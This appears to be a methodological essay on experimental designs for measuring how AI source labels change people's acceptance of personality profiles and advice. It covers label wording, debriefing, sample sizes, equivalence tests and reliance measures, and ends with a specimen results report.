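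Of the people who read each of the three kinds, a third would see no label, a third a human-expert label and a third an AI label, which makes nine groups. Assigning people at random ensures that the groups differ only by chance before anyone reads anything.

Each genuine profile can be used twice. If Maria and Tom gave very different answers, Maria's profile is correct feedback for her and mostly incorrect feedback for Tom. The genuine and incorrect descriptions then consist of the same texts, so neither set can be better written. The two people in each pair need to have given clearly different answers, because a profile borrowed from someone similar would be largely right.

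The descriptions should also have the same length, layout and delivery time under every label. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, restricting the length and speed of the AI's output removed its 4.1-point lead over debaters who had extra coaching. If AI-labelled descriptions were longer than the others, a researcher could easily mistake an effect of length for an effect of the label.

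Each profile should contain equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable statements. For the generic profiles, a separate group, shown no labels, can first rate how flattering each statement is and how well it describes them. The researcher can then pair favourable statements with unfavourable ones that are true of about as many people. For the genuine profiles, the researcher can write a favourable and an unfavourable description of each trait. A thrifty person might read "you are careful with money" or "you can be reluctant to spend money on others". Halperin's experiment suggested that the source matters mainly for unflattering descriptions, so the researcher should report the label effect separately for favourable and unfavourable statements.

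A researcher can't fix the words of a live conversation in advance, but can have the same people talk to both groups. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches*, Barger (2025) used five professional coaches for hour-long sessions about a personal goal. Some clients believed their coach was an AI, which appeared as a talking avatar, and others knew their coach was human. The coaches did not know which role they were playing, so they couldn't adjust their behaviour to it. Barger expected clients to form a stronger working relationship with the human coach, but their ratings did not differ significantly. An avatar can also affect people, so an experiment on the label alone should give both groups a coach with the same appearance and voice.

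### Wording the labels

Each label needs one version with the claim of personal analysis and one without it:

| Label | No claim of personal analysis | Claim of personal analysis |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Here is a description of a personality." | "Here is a description of a personality, based on your answers." |
| Human expert | "Here is a description of a personality, written by a psychologist." | "Here is a description of a personality, written by a psychologist and based on your answers." |
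| AI | "Here is a description of a personality, written by an AI." | "Here is a description of a personality, written by an AI and based on your answers." |

A company might well put "our advanced AI analysed your data" above a profile. This notice combines three manipulations: the mention of an AI, praise for its ability, and the claim that the result is personal. ("Our" could also matter if customers have an opinion of the company.) To separate the three effects, a researcher would add one element at a time, using "an AI wrote this", then "an advanced AI wrote this", then "an advanced AI wrote this from your answers".

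It is hard to compare AI and human labels without also comparing expertise. The word "psychologist" implies training, whereas "an AI" doesn't imply any particular skill. Gallegos and colleagues described both their AI and human sources as experts, which made the comparison between them fairer. But this meant that the AI label differed from no label in two ways, because it named an AI and also claimed expertise. If "expert" raised support for the policy by a point and "AI" lowered it by a point, the researchers would have found no difference between the AI label and no label. An extra group could see the AI label without the word "expert" to help separate the two effects.

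Participants in every group picked a number from 1 to 10 before reading. In the labelled groups the number supposedly selected one of several AI models or experts, and in the unlabelled group it selected a message. All three groups therefore went through the same steps.

Readers must notice the label for it to affect them, so it should appear above the description and again beside the questions. Festor's team found a significant penalty only in the experiment that repeated the label on every page.

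### What to ask, and when

Participants should first answer questions about acceptance, including how accurate the description is and how well each statement fits them. They could also make a choice that costs them money. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI donated about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers. A personality experiment could let participants spend part of a bonus on a longer report from the same source.

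Researchers should ask about the source only after participants have judged the output, because asking earlier would reveal the purpose of the study and make everyone think about authorship. They should begin with an open question such as "Who or what do you think produced this description?" They can then ask what participants were told about the source, with "nothing" as one of the answers, and finally what participants believe, on a scale from "definitely a person" to "definitely an AI". The last two questions are the manipulation check, which tests whether participants noticed the label and whether they believed it.

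The unlabelled group should answer the same questions. Their beliefs about the author show what the AI label is being compared with, and their memories of the label show how many people report one by mistake. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment remembered a label they had never seen. Researchers can also ask, as Gallegos and colleagues did, whether people had wondered about the author before the question came up, because an unlabelled reader who assumed an AI author from the start is different from one who guesses when asked.

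If participants are asked at the end who wrote the text, their opinion of it may influence their answer. Someone who dislikes a profile, for example, could decide that a machine wrote it. To measure how believable the label is, the researcher could ask a small extra group whether they believe it just after they see it and before they read the profile, and leave this group out of the main comparison. If participants return for several sessions, they can answer the source questions after the last one.

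### Deception and debriefing

Some participants in these experiments will see a false label. In the therapy trial by Hlynsson and colleagues, the consent form warned participants that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment. After the trial, the researchers offered to tell participants who had written their feedback, and only about 20% wanted to know.

Google DeepMind's researchers had invented the investment funds, the supplements and the charities that supposedly received donations. At the end, all participants saw a video and a written explanation, then took a compulsory quiz on them.

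A compulsory explanation seems better for personality feedback, because generic descriptions can change how people see themselves. Someone who has just read that they seem controlled but are insecure underneath should learn that everyone else in their group read the same thing. If participants know one another, the researcher should wait to explain until all have finished, so that the first ones can't warn the rest.

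Warning people about deception is fairer to them, but it probably makes them more suspicious of every label. This may be one reason the labels in the therapy trial only partly changed people's beliefs about the author.

Researchers can avoid false labels in some designs. For a generic description, they could ask a psychologist and an AI to choose suitable statements independently from the same list of 60, then use only the statements that both chose. The labels "a psychologist chose these statements" and "an AI chose these statements" would then both be true. The claim that the description was based on the reader's answers would still be false, so researchers would need to explain this afterwards to any group that saw it.

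### How many people the experiment needs

An experiment needs about 392 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, according to the formula used for the older computer experiments. Finding no difference with this many people still doesn't show that the label is harmless. Showing that requires an equivalence test.

The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, for example 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a gain larger than 0.2 and a loss larger than 0.2. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If the label truly has no effect, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of passing is

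$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.645 + 1.282)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 428$$

The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% error rate for each test, and 1.282 to a 10% chance of failing each test, which leaves an 80% chance of passing both.

The figure of 428 people per group depends heavily on the assumption that the true effect is zero. If the label really raises acceptance by 0.1, which is still within the limits, a study of that size would pass the test only about 42% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,237 people per group.

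In the policy experiment, Gallegos and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of 3 points between the AI and human labels. If they had also set 3 points as their limit for equivalence, the AI label would have counted as equivalent to no label, because the 90% interval for the difference ran from about −1.4 to 1.7 points. But they hadn't set a limit in advance, and a researcher who picks one after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the data satisfy.

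An experiment can also find neither a difference nor equivalence. When Hlynsson and colleagues compared feedback that an AI had actually written with feedback that a human had written, they estimated a 79% probability that the difference was smaller than their limit of 0.3 standard deviations. They classed the result as undecided.

Measuring the label effect separately for generic, genuine and incorrect descriptions takes 3,528 people, with 392 in each of nine groups. Varying the claim of personal analysis as well doubles that to 7,056. It would be sensible to start with a smaller experiment that uses only the generic description and three labels, each with and without the claim. With 196 people in each of these six groups, 1,176 in total, 392 people would see each label. That would be enough to estimate the label effect averaged over both versions of the claim.

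That sample would be too small to show whether the label works differently when the description is presented as personal, because the test compares two differences, each with its own error. Detecting a change of 0.2 in the label effect would take 784 people in each of four groups.

### Adjusting for people who don't believe the label

Suppose that an AI label raises acceptance by 0.14 standard deviations on average, and that 70% of the people who saw it believed it. If it had no effect on the others, the effect among believers must be

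$$\frac{0.14}{0.70} = 0.20$$

Disbelief also makes the effect harder to detect. Finding an average difference of 0.14 takes 800 people per group, about twice as many as finding one of 0.20.

The calculation assumes that the label had no effect on people who disbelieved it, which may be wrong. Someone who thinks the label is a lie might trust the whole description less. If the label lowered acceptance by 0.10 among disbelievers, the effect among believers would have to be about 0.24 to produce the same average effect. But people counted as disbelievers may only be unsure, and the label could still influence them. If it raised their acceptance by 0.10, the effect among believers would be about 0.16.

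The 0.20 also includes people who would have believed that an AI wrote the description even without the label. Suppose that 30% of the unlabelled group believed this, and that the same share of the labelled group would have believed it without the label. The label then increased belief in an AI author by only 40 percentage points, from 30% to 70%. If the label works only by changing this belief, and never makes anyone less likely to suspect an AI, its effect on the people it convinced is 0.14/0.40, or 0.35, which is consistent with an average of 0.20 across all believers in the labelled group.

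Removing participants who disbelieve the label can make it appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose 70% of people are trusting and rate a profile 5 out of 7, while 30% are sceptical and rate it 4. The label changes nobody's rating, so the labelled and unlabelled groups both average 4.7. If the sceptics also disbelieve the label and the researcher removes them from the labelled group, that group's average rises to 5.0. The unlabelled group still includes its sceptics and averages 4.7, so the label appears to add 0.3 points.

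When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people from only the labelled groups, the difference between the AI label and no label barely changed, so the exclusions probably caused little bias in that case. The main result should still include everyone, because it then estimates the effect of displaying a label. A government or company can control whether a label is displayed, but can't make people believe it.

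### One label or several for each person

An experiment needs far fewer people if each of them sees both labelled and unlabelled texts. A generous rater is generous to both, so the generosity cancels out in the comparison. If people's ratings of the two texts have a correlation of 0.5, then 196 people who each rate one text with the label and one without provide as much information as 784 people split into two groups. The researcher should swap which text has the label for half of the participants, so that each text appears equally often with and without it.

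However, Zehnle's meta-analysis suggests that the contrast between labelled and unlabelled outputs can exaggerate the label's effect. This design is therefore better suited to a news feed, where some posts have labels, than to a personality profile that people receive on its own.

A compromise is to give each person several texts, all with the same label or all without one, so that nobody sees both labelled and unlabelled texts. If each person rates five texts and the correlation between ratings is again 0.5, the experiment needs about 235 people per group instead of 392, because the average of five ratings is more reliable than a single rating.

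People who see a label repeatedly may stop noticing it or learn from experience how far to trust it. To study this, the researcher should keep each person in the same labelling condition throughout. Otherwise someone who saw an AI label in the first week may assume that an unlabelled profile in the second week also came from an AI. The first session gives the cleanest estimate of the label's effect, and later sessions show whether the effect grows or fades. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly accounted for how many conversations each person had already had, and confirmed that the AI's advantage was present in the first.

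They also contacted participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 people gave their opinions on the same policies. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which would make a label's long-term effect difficult to study. A label that removed a tenth of the AI's influence would make a difference of 1.3 points on the day but only 0.2 points months later, and even a very large experiment could miss a difference of 0.2 points. A follow-up after a week or two would be more likely to detect the label's effect.

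### Using many texts

A label may help some texts and harm others, so an experiment with a single text can't support a general conclusion. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's advantage over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policy issues. Some of that spread must be chance, but the choice of issue could have tripled the advantage reported by a researcher who tested only one.

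Suppose that the true label effect varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.15. For an experiment with *n* people per group and *k* texts, where each person reads one text, the standard error of the average label effect is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n} + \frac{0.15^2}{k}}$$

Adding participants reduces only the first term. With 392 people per group, the number of texts makes this difference:

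| Number of texts | Standard error | Smallest average effect the experiment can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Using 30 texts instead of one more than halves the smallest effect an experiment can detect with the same number of participants. An experiment with only one text can't show how much the label's effect varies between texts.

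Gallegos and colleagues used four messages, while *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covered 707 political issues. Varied statements of generic feedback are easy to write, so a researcher could collect 60 suitable ones and give each reader a random 12, half favourable and half unfavourable, so that every statement appears under every label.

The analysis must also let the label effect differ from one text to another. A model that adjusts only for some texts getting higher ratings than others treats the label effect as identical for every text, which makes the average effect look more certain than it is.

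## How to tell over-trust from justified acceptance

Over-trust means accepting outputs more than their accuracy warrants, so measuring acceptance alone isn't enough to identify it. If people accept an output more readily when it has an AI label, they may now trust it too much, or they may have been too sceptical before. For example, if a navigation app finds the quickest route nine times out of ten and a driver usually ignores it, a label that persuades the driver to follow it more often is probably useful.

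Generic feedback is a confusing case because much of it is true. Like Forer's students, readers go wrong in what they conclude about the source. They may think the AI has understood them, when it could have written the same sentences about nearly anyone.

To tell over-trust from justified acceptance, a researcher has to ask separately how accurate the description is, how specific it is to the reader, and how much the reader trusts the system. Suppose that Leila and Owen both rate a generic profile 6 out of 7 for accuracy. Leila says it would fit most people equally well, and rates the system's ability to tell people apart 2 out of 7. Owen thinks the profile fits him much better than it would fit others, and rates that ability 6. Only Owen has misjudged the system, but a researcher who asked only about accuracy would see no difference between them.

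Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring what people do. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and warn that people may express high trust in a system because it agrees with them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

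### Comparing a person's own profile with someone else's

For personal feedback, discrimination is how much better people rate their own profiles than profiles that belong to others:

$$\text{discrimination} = \text{mean rating of own profile} - \text{mean rating of another person's profile}$$

In this invented example, four groups rate a profile's accuracy out of 7:

| | Own profile | Another person's profile | Discrimination |
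|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 5.3 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| AI label | 5.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

The AI label raised acceptance of correct profiles by 0.2 and of incorrect ones by 0.5, so discrimination between them fell by 0.3. A company that gave all its customers their own profiles would see only the 0.2 gain, and might reasonably think the label had given people more confidence in a good product.

Detecting over-trust requires the ratings as well as the discrimination score calculated from them. If the label had raised both ratings by 0.5, discrimination would have stayed at 1.4, even though people would have become more willing to accept profiles that were wrong about them.

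The Barnum effect can be described fairly exactly as high acceptance with zero discrimination. A generic profile has no discrimination because everyone reads the same text, so Forer could have shuffled the names on his sketches without changing the mean rating.

Carlson's *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* used a similar comparison to test whether people could recognise their own personality in an astrologer's interpretation of their birth chart. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1976 study by Schroeder and Lesyk in which first-year psychology students could not tell a genuine profile from a generic one by how informative or useful it seemed, but clinical psychology students rated the genuine profile significantly higher. When readers cannot tell the two apart, they may therefore be inexperienced or the profile may be poor. Only a difference in how well labelled and unlabelled groups tell them apart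 is evidence about the label.

Marks and Kammann suggested in 1980 that one strikingly accurate statement may lead someone to accept everything else in a profile, so a lucky statement could also distort the result. If participants rate each statement as well as the whole profile, the researcher can see whether a borrowed profile scored well because of one lucky statement.

If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3, reliably detecting a fall of 0.3 in discrimination requires about 590 people in each of the four groups. Having everyone rate both profiles would cut the total by at least half, provided that people who rate one profile highly don't tend to rate the other low. But seeing two different profiles would make participants aware that one profile might be wrong.

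Even a fall in readers' ability to tell accurate profiles from wrong ones doesn't necessarily show over-trust. Readers who have seen accurate AI profiles elsewhere have some reason to accept the next one when they are unsure. In the experiment, this leads them to accept wrong profiles because the researcher deliberately made half of them wrong. Whether this habit would be a mistake outside the experiment depends on how often real AI profiles are wrong.

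### Two rates for tasks with a right answer

When a question has a right answer, researchers can check whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that the weight of advice and the share of people who switch to the adviser's answer measure how much people rely on advice, not whether they rely on it appropriately, which is harder to measure.

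Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates for this purpose. Each participant gives a first answer, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. The correction rate, which they call relative AI reliance, covers cases in which the person starts out wrong and the AI is right:

$$\text{correction rate} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers that the person corrects}}{\text{all wrong first answers for which the AI is right}}$$

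The retention rate, or relative self-reliance, covers cases in which the person starts out right and the AI is wrong:

$$\text{retention rate} = \frac{\text{right first answers that the person keeps}}{\text{all right first answers for which the AI is wrong}}$$

Unless researchers record a person's answer before showing them the AI's, they can't tell whether the AI misled that person or whether the person would have made the same mistake alone.

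A label can raise one rate and lower the other. Suppose that people answer 100 yes-or-no questions about medicines and disagree with the adviser on 60 of them. The adviser is right in 40 of these disagreements, and the person is right in the other 20. The advice is identical in both groups:

| | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected (out of 40) | 20 (50%) | 26 (65%) |
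| Right first answers kept (out of 20) | 15 (75%) | 12 (60%) |
| Net gain in right answers | 15 | 18 |

The label made people 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the adviser's answer, whether the adviser was right or wrong. They became no better at telling good advice from bad, but they finished with three more right answers because the adviser was right in most of the disagreements.

If the adviser is right in only 20 of the 60 disagreements, then at the same two rates, people without the label would correct 10 answers and spoil 10, for no net gain. People with the label would correct 13 and spoil 16, leaving them with three fewer right answers than before they saw any advice. The label changes behaviour equally in both cases, but it leads to over-trust only when the adviser is weak.

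Schemmer and colleagues measured the two rates in 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right about half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted. People who saw the highlighting corrected 38.9% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, compared with 29.6% in the other group, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They kept 69.5% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, compared with 71.9% in the other group.

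The researchers interpret the 71.9% retention rate as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. The group that saw only verdicts switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of disagreements when the AI was right and 28.1% when it was wrong. These people kept most of their right answers because they rarely changed any answer. With highlighting, the gap between the two switching rates grew to about 8 points, but each rate has a standard error of around 3 points, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

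Average trust ratings were nearly the same with and without highlighting (4.40 and 4.45 on a 7-point scale), even though correction rates differed.

### What the reliance rates leave out

Both rates exclude cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. Schemmer and colleagues left these out because agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. But an AI can do harm by confirming a mistake. Someone who wrongly thinks a mole is harmless may cancel a doctor's appointment after reading the same from an AI, without changing their answer. This matters for personal feedback, much of which repeats what people already believe. Asking people how confident they are before and after the advice would reveal some of this effect.

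Raees and Papangelis describe a scheme that classifies all eight combinations of whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer are right or wrong. Only 2 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used it, while 10 used the correction and retention rates. Nearly all the experiments recruited lay people, and about half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, so it is uncertain how well any of these measures work for professionals.

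Asking for a first answer also has drawbacks. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may stick to an answer because they have already given it. The procedure also differs from many real settings, where people see the AI's recommendation before they have formed a view. To test whether this affects the result, a researcher could ask only a random half of the participants for a first answer and check whether the label changes final accuracy by the same amount in both halves.

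The same paper separates how much advice people follow from how well they choose which advice to follow. Suppose that an AI is right 70% of the time and someone follows 70% of its recommendations on yes-or-no questions. This looks well judged, but if they choose at random which ones to follow, their expected accuracy is

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

or 58%. They would have done better to follow every recommendation and score 70%.

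People can reach the same accuracy while relying on an AI very differently. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two changes to the same AI system that both raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. After one change, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. After the other, they follow 90%, and the 10% they reject are also correct. If an evaluation of a label reported only final accuracy, both cases would get the same score.

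People who accept an AI's wrong answer sometimes could not have done better. Schemmer and colleagues note that if an AI's errors have no recognisable pattern, people should always follow it when it is more accurate than they are and never when it is less accurate. They can selectively reject wrong answers only when something distinguishes those answers from the right ones. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the two rates to an AI with systematic errors, which people have a chance of learning to spot.

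### Experiments with inaccurate advice

Most experiments on how people respond to wrong AI advice give every group advice from an AI and vary how it is presented. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice less than half the time, in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations increased the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but according to the paper, this isn't evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

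Other explanations have raised one of the two rates and lowered the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people kept fewer of their right answers when the explanation included examples than when they saw no explanation. But they corrected more of their wrong answers than people whose explanations listed only the features behind the AI's decision. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports the reverse among 126 people classifying images. Seeing both an explanation and the AI's confidence score helped people resist wrong advice, but made them less likely to accept right advice than people who did not receive both. A label could likewise make people generally more willing to follow an AI or generally more wary.

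The compatibility badges in Agudo and Matute's experiments had no basis, but they increased support for political candidates compared with a group that saw no badges. That extra support was therefore unwarranted, although people had little other information to judge by.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that much personal advice has no right answer to check against. The stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests a way to test for over-trust without one. The researchers assigned the AI one of six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of the participant's own choice. If people move equally far towards whichever ranking the AI recommends, their movement can't depend on which ranking is better. Their final choices could still be reasonable, since the researchers had picked stocks that supported several reasonable rankings, but people would be wrong to conclude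 from the AI's argument that it had found the best one. In the experiment, participants who started further from the AI's ranking moved more towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct.

Direct evidence about labels is scarce. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists judged identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label. The label didn't change how much they relied on the advice or how accurate their decisions were. A researcher who had asked only for ratings might have concluded that the label protected the radiologists from errors.

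Complaints about outcomes are weak evidence of over-trust. In a survey that Rahman and colleagues cite, nearly a third of Americans who followed financial advice from generative AI said it had hurt their finances. Some may have trusted bad advice, but sound investments can also lose money, and the figure comes without a comparison group of people who followed human advisers.

### Measures beyond ratings

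Feedback can change how people describe themselves. In Delaney and Woodyard's 1974 astrology experiment, people whose horoscopes described them as dominant later rated themselves as more dominant, on questions from a standard personality inventory, than people told the opposite. A horoscope is no evidence of how dominant someone is, so people had no good reason to be influenced by it.

An evaluation could use the same method, giving each person a profile that randomly describes them as high or low in dominance, with or without an AI label. Suppose people who read the high profile later rate their own dominance 0.4 points above those who read the low one when the profiles are unlabelled, and 0.7 points above when they are labelled. The label has then increased the profile's influence by 0.3 points.

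This measure can't distinguish a new belief from someone repeating words they have just read. Dickson and Kelly also note that the 1974 experiment left it unclear whether anyone's behaviour changed. But some evidence suggests that such beliefs can last. *The effect of horoscopes on women’s relationships* (2001) describes research, including a study of 799 people by Pawlik and Buse, suggesting that people who know the traits attributed to their star sign answer personality questionnaires to match.

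If people come to see themselves as a profile describes them, their later answers will seem to confirm it. Lee proposes a study of whether an AI's predictions about people also change how those people act, which could make false predictions come true. Researchers should measure the relevant traits before participants read their profiles, so that these effects don't inflate the profiles' apparent accuracy.

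Participants can also show confidence in a system by paying for a longer report or by disclosing something private, such as their income, to improve it. Both require giving something up, so people are less likely to do them out of politeness than to give a high rating. But some people enjoy paying for horoscopes they don't believe. Others may confide in an AI because they don't expect to be judged, rather than because they think it is insightful. Refusing to disclose may likewise reflect a concern for privacy.

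Researchers could also test whether people rely on the same system later. After the profile, participants could answer quiz questions with the system's help, and researchers could calculate the correction and retention rates for each label. This would be the most direct test of whether accepting a vague description leads people to follow bad advice. It could miss misplaced trust that is specific to one task, since someone may believe that an AI understands their personality but not that it knows geography.

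Few researchers have checked how long these effects last, and Raees and Papangelis say that how reliance develops over time is under-explored. In 1981, Snyder and Newburg waited only ten minutes before testing what students remembered of their personality profiles. Dickson and Kelly recommended waiting several weeks.

Rahman and colleagues cite conversations with an AI that reduced conspiracy beliefs by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. But a delayed test misses everyone who drops out. If people who disliked their profile are less likely to return, those who remain will seem more trusting than the original group.

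### A specimen report

A report of a label effect should state the comparison, give acceptance of correct and incorrect outputs separately, and show how uncertain each difference is. This specimen uses the invented ratings from above, with a standard deviation of 1.3:

Researchers randomly assigned 2,400 adults to four equal groups. Participants read either their own personality profile or that of someone with very different answers, with either an AI label or no statement about the source, and rated its accuracy from 1 to 7. The label raised the mean rating of people's own profiles from 5.3 to 5.5 (difference 0.2, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.35) and that of other people's profiles from 3.9 to 4.4 (difference 0.5, interval 0.35 to 0.65). The gap between the two fell from 1.4 to 1.1 (difference −0.3, interval −0.51 to −0.09), so the label made people more willing to accept profiles that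 were wrong about them and less able to tell these from correct ones. Participants could also spend part of a £1 bonus on a longer report, and they spent an average of 21p with the label and 19p without it (difference 2p, interval −1p to 5p). At the end, 78% of those who saw the label and 41% of those who did not thought that an AI had written the profile. All results include participants who disbelieved the label. The experiment had no human label, so it does not show whether people trust an AI more than a psychologist. It also did not test generic profiles or measure anything after the first day.
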